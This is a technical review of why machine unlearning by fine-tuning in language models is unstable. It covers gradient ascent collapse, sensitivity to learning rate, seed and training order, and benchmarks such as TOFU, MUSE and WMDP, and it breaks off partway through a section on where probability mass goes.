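# Optimisation instability in machine unlearning by fine-tuning, and the methods used to stabilise it

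## What is unlearning by fine-tuning, and what counts as instability?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Part of the demand for it is legal, because Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Demand also comes from copyright disputes, and from safety researchers who want language models without detailed knowledge of weapons. Removing an example's influence is harder than deleting a stored record, because every training example has slightly shifted the same set of numbers, the model's weights, and nobody can tell which part of a weight's value came from which example.

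A developer can remove the influence of unwanted data completely by training a new model from scratch on everything else. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, therefore defines the task as getting as close as possible to the retrained model's outputs. But training a large language model even once is expensive, and deletion requests keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart, under a rule that allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot wait and handle both together.

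The usual substitute is a short fine-tuning run that continues training the model with an objective meant to undo the effect of the unwanted data. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is data on which the model should perform as before. In the most common experiments, the run consists of a few passes over 40 to 400 short examples.

Retraining does not set one exact target for unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU* that two models trained on the same retain set with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same forget-set answer, although neither was trained on it. A good unlearned model therefore has to fall within the spread of retrained models.

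### The loss and the two basic methods

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on an answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each correct token, averaged over the answer's tokens. This negative logarithm is 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

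The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Ordinary training moves the weights w a small distance against the gradient:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. The random seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights.

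Many unlearning runs freeze the original weights and train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition to a weight matrix written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with about 16.8 million weights in the full matrix. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses both rank 8 and rank 16 in its experiments. Even with so few trainable parameters, weights and gradients can grow uncontrollably during unlearning, according to the analysis in *Stable Forgetting* (2025).

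Most of the methods in this field minimise some version of one objective:

L_total = L_f + λL_r

L_f is a forget loss, which falls as the model loses its grip on the forget set. L_r is a retain loss, usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, and λ sets how much retention counts. Gradient ascent is the simplest case. It drops the retain term and takes L_f to be the negative of the ordinary loss on the forget set F, so that the update runs uphill:

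w ← w + η∇L(F, w)

Gradient difference adds descent on the retain set R:

w ← w + η∇L(F, w) − ηλ∇L(R, w)

Maini and colleagues set λ to 1 and draw one random retain example for every forget example, which keeps the cost proportional to the size of the forget set. A common variant replaces the retain loss with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. (Papers often shorten gradient difference to "GD", which everywhere else in machine learning means gradient descent.)

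Gradient ascent has no minimum to converge to because its objective is unbounded below. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that the loss on retained data explodes within tens of steps.

### Curvature, in one variable

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and training has left it near the bottom of a valley at w = 0, where the loss is ½hw². A larger curvature h means a narrower, steeper valley. The slope at w is hw, so one step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w.

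With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature h of 5, each step halves the weight's distance from the minimum. If h is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but lands closer to the minimum on the other side. If h is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and each overshoot is larger than the last. Descent diverges once ηh exceeds 2, so a learning rate that works in one region can fail in another where the curvature is higher.

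Each step of ascent in the same valley multiplies w by 1 + ηh, which exceeds 1 for any positive curvature h and learning rate η. A smaller learning rate makes the weight move away more slowly but doesn't stop it. With gradient difference, if the forget and retain losses share the same minimum and have curvatures h_f and h_r, the multiplier becomes 1 − η(λh_r − h_f). If h_f is 6 and h_r is 4, the weight drifts away at λ = 1. At λ = 2, small steps return it to the minimum where it started, so the model forgets nothing.

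In a real model, the loss has a curvature in every direction the weights can move. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures, and the descent step near a minimum becomes w ← (I − ηH)w, where I is the identity matrix. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction and is the usual measure of sharpness.

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) analyse the combined update for models with many weights, assuming that the trained model starts with zero gradient on every example. They call the process stable when the weights stay near the old minimum, which means that unlearning has failed, and they treat leaving the minimum as success. This seems right as far as it goes, but a linear analysis can't distinguish a model that has left the minimum and forgotten the intended data from one that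 has left and is breaking down.

### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Because the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning, and training a reference model on the retain set alone takes little compute.

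Model utility is TOFU's score for how well a model keeps what it should. It uses three measures: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the generated text and that answer, and the probability of that answer relative to wrong ones. Each is computed on three sets of questions, about retained fictional authors, real authors and world facts, which gives nine scores. Model utility is their harmonic mean, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

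Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the unlearned model with the reference model. The test uses each model's truth ratio on every forget-set question, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, adjusted for length. It measures the largest gap, D, between the two models' cumulative distributions of this ratio. Researchers conventionally treat the models as indistinguishable by this test if the p-value is above 0.05. Papers often report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value instead, so zero is the best possible score and −20 is very poor.

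A p-value depends on sample size as well as on the gap, D. With n questions it is roughly 2·exp(−nD²), so a gap of 0.2 gives about 0.4 on the 1% split, 0.0007 on the 5% split and 0.0000002 on the 10% split. The first passes comfortably and the other two fail. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is, and reports a baseline that passes at 0.58 even though the model has collapsed. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), most methods reach an acceptable score on the 1% split, but only two do so on the 10% split with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The wording of the reference answer also matters, as *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows by switching between original and paraphrased answers. A forget quality score is therefore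 of little use unless it is reported with its split and a utility score.

MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can continue a forgotten passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether it still performs on the retain set. It also tracks how results change as forget sets grow and requests accumulate. Its privacy score, PrivLeak, uses an attack that tries to distinguish forget-set passages from passages the model never saw, mostly by their lower loss. The score compares how well the attack works on the unlearned model and on a retrained model, and should be near zero. A large negative score means too little forgetting, while a large positive score means too much, which also leaks information because an abnormally high loss shows that the passage was treated specially.

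WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen as proxies for information too dangerous to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions, while *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 3,668. The aim is to lower accuracy towards 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and to preserve scores on general tests of knowledge and conversation. Unlike the other two benchmarks, WMDP starts from off-the-shelf models, so there is no retrained model to compare with.

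### Three senses of instability

Researchers use "unstable" for at least three different problems.

Some instability happens within a single training run. The loss may diverge, ending in what Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named catastrophic collapse. Training may also oscillate. When Maini and colleagues ran gradient difference on TOFU, utility dropped sharply while forget quality rose, then slowly recovered as forget quality fell. They also saw models produce gibberish after only two passes over the data, including an answer about an author's career that ended in "running running running". Detecting this kind of instability requires measuring the model throughout the run, since the final score may be taken when the model happens to be doing well.

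Instability between runs means that two runs which should be equivalent produce different results. The learning rate is the most familiar cause. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), gradient difference failed to forget at small learning rates and destroyed performance on the retain set at large ones. Tuning doesn't always fix this. In *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), the search for gradient difference settings on TOFU's 5% split selected a forget loss weight of 0.0, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. For gradient ascent, the search selected a learning rate ten times lower for the 10% split than for the 5% split.

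Results also depend on two random seeds, one for training the original model and one for unlearning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show that repeating the unlearning from a single trained model, which is common practice, can't average out the variation caused by the training seed. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers, with 75 training seeds. They also ran a small test on TOFU's 1% split with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where gradient ascent from five training seeds gave results spanning nearly the full range of both utility and forget quality. Five seeds is a small sample, and because each trained model was unlearned only once, the test can't separate the effects of the two seeds. Not every method varies this much. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026)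 reports an improvement about thirty times the standard deviation across seeds, though over only three seeds.

The effect of unlearning can also depend on the order in which the model originally learned things. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders and then unlearned one of them, a set of safety refusals. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 20% across orders, and forgetting was often slowest when the refusals had been learned last. Their theory, for linear models, follows the same reasoning as the one-variable case. If ascent multiplies a displacement by 1 + ηh at every step, it does the same to any difference between two starting models, so a small initial gap grows exponentially. The theory covers methods that use only forget-set gradients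 and does not establish how far a retain term would help.

The last kind of instability appears after the unlearning run, when a small change to the final weights brings the knowledge back. The standard test is relearning. In a typical version, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* fine-tunes the unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forgotten examples for 64 steps and tracks how much of the original probability returns on all 400. Dorna and colleagues add a test that involves no training, in which they round the weights to 4-bit precision, a routine way to reduce the resources needed to run a model.

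A remedy for one of these problems need not cure the others. Cutting the learning rate can prevent collapse merely because it prevents forgetting. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a forget loss with a lower bound, was introduced in response to collapse, but it remained sensitive to training order in experiments by Yu and colleagues. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the log-probability of the refusals fell by 1.9 when the model had learned them first and by 0.05 when it had learned them last. Lanyon and colleagues studied an image-classification method that shrinks selected weights and involves no fine-tuning. Their corrected version is deterministic, so repeated runs from one trained model agree exactly, but its accuracy on the forgotten class still varied across training seeds, with a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points.

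## Which sensitivities come from fine-tuning itself?

Unlearning uses the same optimisers and adapters as other fine-tuning, so some of its instability may be unrelated to forgetting. Developers can manage that part with standard measures, such as lowering the learning rate or running a few more seeds. Instability caused by the forget loss may persist at every setting until they change the loss.

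### The learning-rate limit

The multiplier 1 − ηh, which keeps descent stable only while ηh is below 2, also governs the gap between two runs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, follow two nearby sets of weights under the same updates. One step changes the gap e between them to

e ← (I − ηMH)e

Here M, the preconditioner, is a matrix that rescales the gradient; for plain gradient descent it is the identity. The gap shrinks to zero if η stays below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of M^½HM^½, which is the sharpness after rescaling. As η approaches that limit, the decrease in loss that theory guarantees per step also shrinks to zero. When pre-training models with 93 and 170 million parameters, Zhou and colleagues cut the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from zero, to 16 steps. The loss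 spiked and then stalled, and larger learning rates gave higher spikes. Those runs involved no unlearning, so a loss spike during unlearning is not by itself evidence that the forget loss caused it.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. This rescaling helps when curvature differs between weights. If two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.02 to stay stable, and at 0.01 the second weight covers only 1% of its remaining distance per step. A preconditioner that shrinks the first weight's steps a hundredfold makes both effective curvatures 1 and raises the learning-rate limit to 2. Zhou and colleagues treat the preconditioner M as fixed, but Adam's changes throughout training, so the formula is only a guide to real runs.

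Adam also makes the learning rate, η, roughly the distance a weight moves per step while its gradient keeps the same sign. Adam divides by the gradient's size, so this holds even when the gradient is tiny, and multiplying the whole loss by ten barely changes the updates.

Below the limit, the learning rate has little practical effect on where gradient descent ends up. In the idealised valley, 100 steps bring the weight to 0.6% of its starting distance from the minimum when ηh is 0.05, and to 0.003% when ηh is 0.1. For most purposes these results are the same. Gradient ascent diverges at every learning rate, and the same 100 steps move the weight to about 130 times its starting distance when ηh is 0.05 and 13,800 times when ηh is 0.1. Doubling the learning rate therefore changes the outcome by a factor of about a hundred, and the number of steps matters just as much. With a retain term, the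 balance between the curvatures of the forget and retain sets determines which of these behaviours occurs, as in the analysis by Chang and Khanna.

### Why longer pre-training can make a model more fragile

A weight change of the same size can also damage one model more than another. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this difference to the length of pre-training, the initial training on general text.

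Springer and colleagues began with public checkpoints from the pre-training of three language models, one with 1 billion parameters (OLMo-1B) and two with 7 billion. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions or to answer questions about images, tuning the learning rate separately each time. Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always improved the model. After instruction tuning, however, the OLMo-1B checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and roughly matched the one pre-trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

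Those checkpoints came from single training runs in which the learning rate was falling, so a later checkpoint differed in more than the amount of text. To remove this confound, the team trained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters and 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random Gaussian noise to the finished weights:

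w̃ = w + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Σ is the covariance of the weights' random starting values, and γ sets the size of the noise. The effect was measured by perplexity on general web text, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. For any fixed γ, the noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pre-training, an effect called progressive sensitivity. At first, the improvement from extra pre-training outweighs the added fragility, but eventually the fragility outweighs the improvement, so the noisy model's perplexity falls and then rises as pre-training continues. With more noise, the rise begins earlier in pre-training.

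Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern on mathematics, code and question answering. A smaller learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model also learned the new task less well. For four of the datasets, perplexity on web text eventually got worse with longer pre-training, even at the learning rate that was best for the new task.

A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. During pre-training, the network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss, but it also makes the network sensitive to noise in another direction, which adds an expected 2dγ²σ to the disturbed model's loss, where d is the network's width. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the loss and adds 1, while a feature of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15. Once pre-training reaches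 features weaker than 0.5, more of it makes the disturbed model worse.

The evidence does not support reading progressive sensitivity as rising sharpness. Near a minimum, the average damage from random noise depends on the noise-weighted sum of curvatures over all directions, and the largest eigenvalue is only one of those curvatures. Zhou and colleagues saw the largest eigenvalue fall steeply early in pre-training, whereas Springer and colleagues compare finished models, so the two studies look at different points in training.

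### Does this carry over to unlearning?

No one seems to have unlearned the same data from models with different amounts of pre-training and compared the stability of the runs, so the link to unlearning is an inference, though a fairly direct one. The noise test has no training objective, so any procedure that moves the weights by a similar amount should harm a model more if it was pre-trained for longer.

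Overtraining lowered OLMo-1B's scores on standard tests by two or three per cent, whereas a model that collapses during unlearning produces gibberish. Progressive sensitivity could therefore account for part of a gradual decline in utility, but it looks far too weak to explain a collapse. Its effect on unlearning has not been tested directly, though a test would take little compute because OLMo's intermediate checkpoints are public. Researchers could fine-tune each checkpoint on TOFU's fictional author profiles and then run the same unlearning procedure on all of them.

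The nearest evidence compares facts learned in pre-training with facts learned in fine-tuning, rather than models pre-trained for different lengths of time. In multimodal models, which take images as well as text, *PULSE* (2025) reports that unlearning facts from fine-tuning reduced general ability by at most about 10%, whereas unlearning facts from pre-training reduced it by over 90%. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran NPO with identical settings on real and invented people and landmarks. The model forgot most of the invented facts, which it had learned in fine-tuning, within one pass over the data, but it forgot the real ones much more slowly.

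Chew and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. A model can always forget facts added by fine-tuning, without losing retained knowledge, by returning to its weights from before the fine-tuning. Pre-trained facts have no such earlier model to return to, and the team proves that forgetting them must sacrifice some retained knowledge. The proof assumes a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights that grows with the square of the distance. Chew and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Still, the measurements give reason to suspect that TOFU, which uses only facts from fine-tuning, understates how much damage unlearning does elsewhere.

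### Random seeds and the starting model

Seed variance was a known nuisance in fine-tuning small language models years before unlearning became a popular topic. For unlearning, Lanyon and colleagues separate the effects of the training seed and the unlearning seed with a short formula. If researchers train I models and run unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average result is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

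Repeating unlearning on the same model reduces only the variance from the unlearning seed. For UNSIR, a method for image classifiers, the average variance of accuracy on the forgotten class was 38.6 squared percentage points from the training seed and 22.9 from the unlearning seed. Averaging ten unlearning runs on one model would therefore give a standard deviation of 6.4 points, while averaging one run on each of ten models trained with different seeds would give 2.5 points.

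The training seed does not always contribute the most variance. With a method that gives random labels to the images to be forgotten, the unlearning seed contributed about six times as much as the training seed when the target was part of a class. Still, a benchmark score from a single starting model is a poor guide to results on another, and training several is practical at small scale. Lanyon and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train a new 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU.

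In the image experiments, models retrained from scratch typically varied less from seed to seed than unlearned models did when the training seed changed. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce models that score alike but respond differently to unlearning. Yu and colleagues saw something similar in language models. Two fine-tuned Llama models gave nearly identical predictions on the forget and retain prompts, then diverged once unlearning began.

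### How ascent widens a gap

For linear models with a squared loss, Yu and colleagues derive the divergence exactly. If training order leaves the weights of two models Δ₀ apart, then after t steps of gradient ascent on the forget set the difference is

Δ_t = (I + ηH_f)^t Δ₀

where H_f is the Hessian of the forget loss. This is the equation for the gap between two descent runs with the minus sign turned into a plus. If ηh is 0.1 in some direction, 50 steps of descent shrink a gap in that direction to 0.5% of its size, and 50 steps of ascent enlarge it 117 times. Directions that the forget examples do not touch have zero curvature, and there the gap stays as it was.

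An unlearned model counts as successful here if its predictions lie within some tolerance of a retrained model's. If the predictions of the two unlearned models differ by more than twice that tolerance, no retrained model can be close enough to both, so the same procedure must fail on at least one of them.

Real language models are not linear, so experiments are needed to show whether the effect matters in a short run. Yu and colleagues repeated unlearning on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four random seeds and plotted 95% confidence intervals for the log-probability of the forgotten refusals. The intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened steadily. The theory predicts this widening, but the result is weak support for it, because the log-probability has no lower limit and a spread that stayed proportional to it would widen too.

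The differences between training orders are harder to dismiss. One pass of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rephrasings by 14.9 if the model had learned to refuse in the first of its four fine-tuning stages, but by only 2.9 if it had learned this in the last. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to refuse last, the log-probability rose by 0.86, although the run was meant to lower it.

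Training order also affected what the model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two wordings of an unsafe answer and one refusal, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. In four orders, only that wording became unlikely. In the other two, where the model had learned the target wording first, the other unsafe wording became less likely too.

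The dependence on order persisted with NPO at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005, and it also persisted under a different schedule for lowering the rate. At the highest rate, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model that had learned the refusals last was both the slowest to forget them and the worst at keeping its other knowledge, although slow forgetting usually protects the rest of the model.

One possible explanation is that the learning rate falls towards the end of training, which leaves the model unusually well fitted to whatever it was trained on last. Another is that later stages had already begun to weaken the effects of earlier ones. Either would be compatible with Chew and colleagues' finding that facts from fine-tuning disappear faster than facts from pre-training, since Yu and colleagues compare only stages within fine-tuning.

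Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: working without knowledge of the model's history, using only gradients from the forget set, and matching retraining. Developers often know their model's history. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) tests a method that uses saved checkpoints. It reports results close to the ideal model when the checkpoints come from before the unwanted data appeared, even if much other training followed. Checkpoints from after the data appeared worked less well.

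### When the learning rate picks the winner

Learning-rate sensitivity can distort both individual runs and comparisons between methods. Chew and colleagues compared two methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget examples towards a random vector. They scored each method by subtracting average performance on forgotten concepts from average performance on retained ones, using questions and images that were not used in unlearning.

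At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which seemed to do nothing, but at 0.00005 KL Min did much better than RMU. Both comparisons used identical settings for the two methods, as did five of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks in the team's survey. The experiment used one seed and low-rank adapters, so the exact margins may not be reliable, but the choice of a shared learning rate clearly affects which method performs better.

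The learning rates selected for different unlearning methods varied by a factor of 200 on LLaVA. The rate was 0.000001 for gradient ascent, 0.00005 for gradient difference and 0.0002 for a method that trains the model to answer that it does not know. With each method tuned separately, KL Min ranked third of nine on LLaVA and RMU fifth, but on a Qwen model RMU ranked fourth and KL Min seventh. Separate tuning therefore removes an unfair advantage, but the ranking still depends on the model.

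The "don't know" method uses no gradient ascent, only ordinary fine-tuning towards a new answer, but it was still sensitive to the learning rate. In a test on questions about fruit with the Qwen model, three of the four learning rates left accuracy on the forget set almost unchanged after eight passes, and only the highest worked. These failures were harmless, since the model stayed as it was, but they show that a narrow range of useful learning rates can come from fine-tuning alone.

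### What the forget objective adds

Some unlearning results hardly vary between seeds. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* tests SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does not need the original model as a reference. It compares plain SimNPO with a version that has an extra term, which pushes the internal representations of forget examples away from those of retain examples. On TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, three seeds gave overall scores of 0.688, 0.692 and 0.691 for plain SimNPO, and 0.785, 0.795 and 0.791 with the extra term. The gain of about 0.10 is very clear, although it is about twenty times the standard deviation of the scores with the extra term, not thirty times as the paper reports.

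All these runs began from the same public checkpoint, so the figures measure only the variance of the unlearning run. The paper's main experiments used a different starting checkpoint, and there plain SimNPO scored 0.713 instead of 0.688, a difference more than ten times the standard deviation across the three seeds. This is a single comparison, but it fits the linear theory, because only runs that start from different models have an initial gap to enlarge. Resistance to relearning also varied more across seeds than the overall score did. For plain SimNPO, a measure of recovered knowledge ranged from 0.310 to 0.352.

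On this evidence, the learning-rate limit and the need to tune each method separately come from fine-tuning, and progressive sensitivity very probably does too. The initial difference between two trained models also comes from fine-tuning, because changing the seed or training order changes the final weights. The forget objective can make this difference grow, because gradient ascent enlarges it, while stable descent shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. Giving the forget loss a lower bound does not fully prevent this growth, since training order also mattered for NPO and SimNPO.

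The theory supports this division better than the experiments do. A proper control would take the models that Yu and colleagues trained in different orders and fine-tune them on an unrelated dataset with ordinary gradient descent. If the results varied as much as they did after unlearning, the dependence on training order would come mostly from fine-tuning itself.

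## Why does gradient ascent make a model collapse?

Gradient ascent usually works at first. As the loss on the forget set rises, the model's answers move towards those of a model trained without that data. Continuing the ascent then damages the model, because the objective has no point at which forgetting is complete.

### A loss with no upper limit

Lowering a correct token's probability p from 1 to 0.01 raises its loss, −log p, by 4.6, and lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss by another 4.6. The first change removes the token from almost everything the model writes and the second makes little practical difference, but both count equally under gradient ascent. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a bounded loss, gives the lack of an upper limit on −log p as a reason for abandoning gradient ascent.

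A missing ceiling would matter less if the slope faded on the way up. A language model first gives every token a score, its logit z, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The slope of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the correct token's logit, and p_i with respect to the logit of any other token i. If each logit could change independently, one step of ascent would lower the correct token's logit by η(1 − p) and raise each of the others by ηp_i. As p approaches zero, the correct token's logit would keep falling by nearly η at every step.

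Suppose that only two answers are possible. Then only the difference z between their logits matters, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Treating z as the single trainable weight gives the update

z ← z − η(1 − p)

With a starting value of 4 and a learning rate of 1, the run goes as follows.

| Step | z | Probability p | Loss | Next fall in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 3.56 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
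| 40 | 2.80 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 55 | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 60 | −0.38 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 65 | −4.45 | 0.01 | 4.46 | 0.99 |
| 70 | −9.43 | 0.00008 | 9.43 | 1.00 |
| 80 | −19.43 | 0.000000004 | 19.43 | 1.00 |

The first 50 steps lower the probability p from 0.98 to 0.88, and the next 15 lower it to 0.01. After that, each step lowers z by about 1, which divides p by about 2.7. The steps grow because their size is η(1 − p) and p is falling. Ordinary training on the same answer also takes steps of size η(1 − p), but they shrink because p is rising.

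*CE-U* (2025) criticises this pattern, in which the gradient is smallest while the model is most confident and largest once it has forgotten. Adam's rescaling shortens the slow start in most real runs, but the later steps still do not shrink. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* leaves plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods for this reason, calling it a degenerate case. In its test of the method, model utility fell to 0.000 and the output turned to noise.

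### Divergence at a constant speed

In a real model, the logits depend on weights that every other prediction also uses, so a gradient that never fades on one answer keeps changing those shared weights. Zhang and colleagues prove how fast this happens in a logistic model, which gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−⟨x, θ⟩)), where x is the input, θ is the vector of weights, and the dot product ⟨x, θ⟩ is the logit.

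Their theorem assumes that the forget set has n_f examples, no more than the number of weights, and that the inputs are linearly independent. The starting weights must not be too long, and the length of every input must lie between two fixed limits. The inputs must also be nearly perpendicular to one another, with a dot product no larger than C₀/n_f for any pair. After t steps of gradient ascent, the distance from the starting weights then satisfies

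C₁ηt/√n_f ≤ ‖θ_t − θ_0‖ ≤ C₂ηt/√n_f

The constants C₀, C₁ and C₂ depend only on the limits on length. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the forget examples' logits. Both bounds grow in proportion to t, so the model diverges linearly. This happens because 1 − p only rises during the run, as the table shows, so every forget logit moves by at least a fixed amount at every step. In the same setting, NPO slows the divergence to logarithmic growth.

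Ascent in the one-variable valley gave exponential growth instead. The two results are consistent because cross-entropy curves upwards only while p is changing appreciably. After that, its graph is close to a straight line, so a run that accelerates at first settles into a constant speed.

The theorem has no retain set, so it does not by itself imply damage to other knowledge. Every update in this model is a weighted sum of the forget inputs, so the prediction for a retained input perpendicular to all of them would stay the same, however much the weights changed. Collapse therefore requires overlap between the forget data and other data. This overlap is large in language, because a question about a forgotten author shares its grammar, format and most of its words with questions about other authors.

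*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) attributes the failure of ascent-based methods mainly to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. When the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should perform about as well on it as on new test data, so lowering performance on the forget set inevitably lowers test performance too. The paper also shows, for logistic regression with forget and retain sets that are not random samples, that correlation between the sets is enough to make a combination of ascent and descent move steadily away from the retrained model.

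Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drift in a synthetic classification task with 200 forget examples, 1,000 retain examples and a model with 128 trainable weights. Gradient ascent and gradient difference both came very close to the retrained model's predictions on the forget set within 1,200 steps, but their distance from the retrained model on the retain set kept growing. The team chose learning rates to keep training stable for the full 2,000 steps, so an oversized step is an unlikely explanation. They accept that some divergence is probably unavoidable, since unlearning is meant to reverse earlier optimisation, and object mainly to how fast the model diverges.

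### How the growth spreads through the network

A logistic model has only one layer of weights. *Stable Forgetting* extends the analysis to feedforward networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function.

Its starting point is that the loss cannot grow without limit unless the logits do. The loss on an answer y equals

log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^(z_j − z_y))

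which is large only if some other logit is far above z_y. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, a loss of 50 requires a gap of at least 39.

The logits are the product of the final weight matrix W and the activations a of the last hidden layer. The length of the logit vector is at most the largest singular value of W times the length of a. For example, if the activations have length 10 and the logits have length 1,000, the largest singular value of W must be at least 100. So if the logits grow without limit while the length of the activations stays below a fixed bound, the final weights must also grow without limit.

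If the activations have no such limit, the final layer's gradient must instead become arbitrarily large at some steps. Its size is the length of the logit gradient times the length of the activations, and the logit gradient does not shrink toward zero under ascent. Gradients can therefore explode even though the logit gradient never exceeds a small constant, because the factors that multiply it on its way to the weights can grow.

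Large final weights then affect the layers below. Backpropagation finds an earlier layer's gradient by multiplying the logit gradient by the weight matrices above that layer, so a tenfold increase in W can make the earlier gradient ten times larger. A second theorem in *Stable Forgetting* concludes that these earlier gradients grow without limit too, under three further assumptions:

- The final activations stay bounded while the loss rises towards its maximum.
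- The layers in between never cancel the signal completely.
- A fixed share of the logit gradient lies along the direction that W stretches most.

The second assumption looks too weak as stated. It only requires the smallest factor by which the intermediate layers scale the signal to be positive at every step, so that factor could shrink towards zero faster than W grows. The proof needs the factor to stay above some fixed positive number, which is probably true of many short runs, though the theorem doesn't establish it.

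Both theorems cover pure gradient ascent in feedforward networks. Language models also contain attention and normalisation layers, and adapter training usually leaves the output layer frozen. A frozen output layer that receives normalised activations can only produce logits up to some maximum, which may be large, so the premise that the loss grows without limit cannot hold exactly. The theorems are better read as describing the direction in which gradient ascent pushes a language model, and how far the model moves has to be measured.

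The evidence for gradient difference is entirely experimental. *Stable Forgetting* trained rank-4 adapters on Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, to forget TOFU's 10% split over 1,000 iterations. The gradient norm climbed to about 100,000 despite the retain term, while a version with bounded adapters stayed between 10 and 100. The growth was much stronger in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers, which is consistent with a theory about feedforward networks. Model utility fell from 0.52 before unlearning to 0.28 in the unbounded run, which also failed to forget successfully, with a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵.

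### Where the probability goes

Growing weights and gradients help explain why the damage keeps increasing, but not why a damaged model so often repeats itself. Changes in the other logits may be part of the reason. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can raise its loss on an answer by lowering that answer's logit or by raising its competitors' logits. Gradient ascent does both, and it raises each competitor's logit in proportion to that competitor's current probability.

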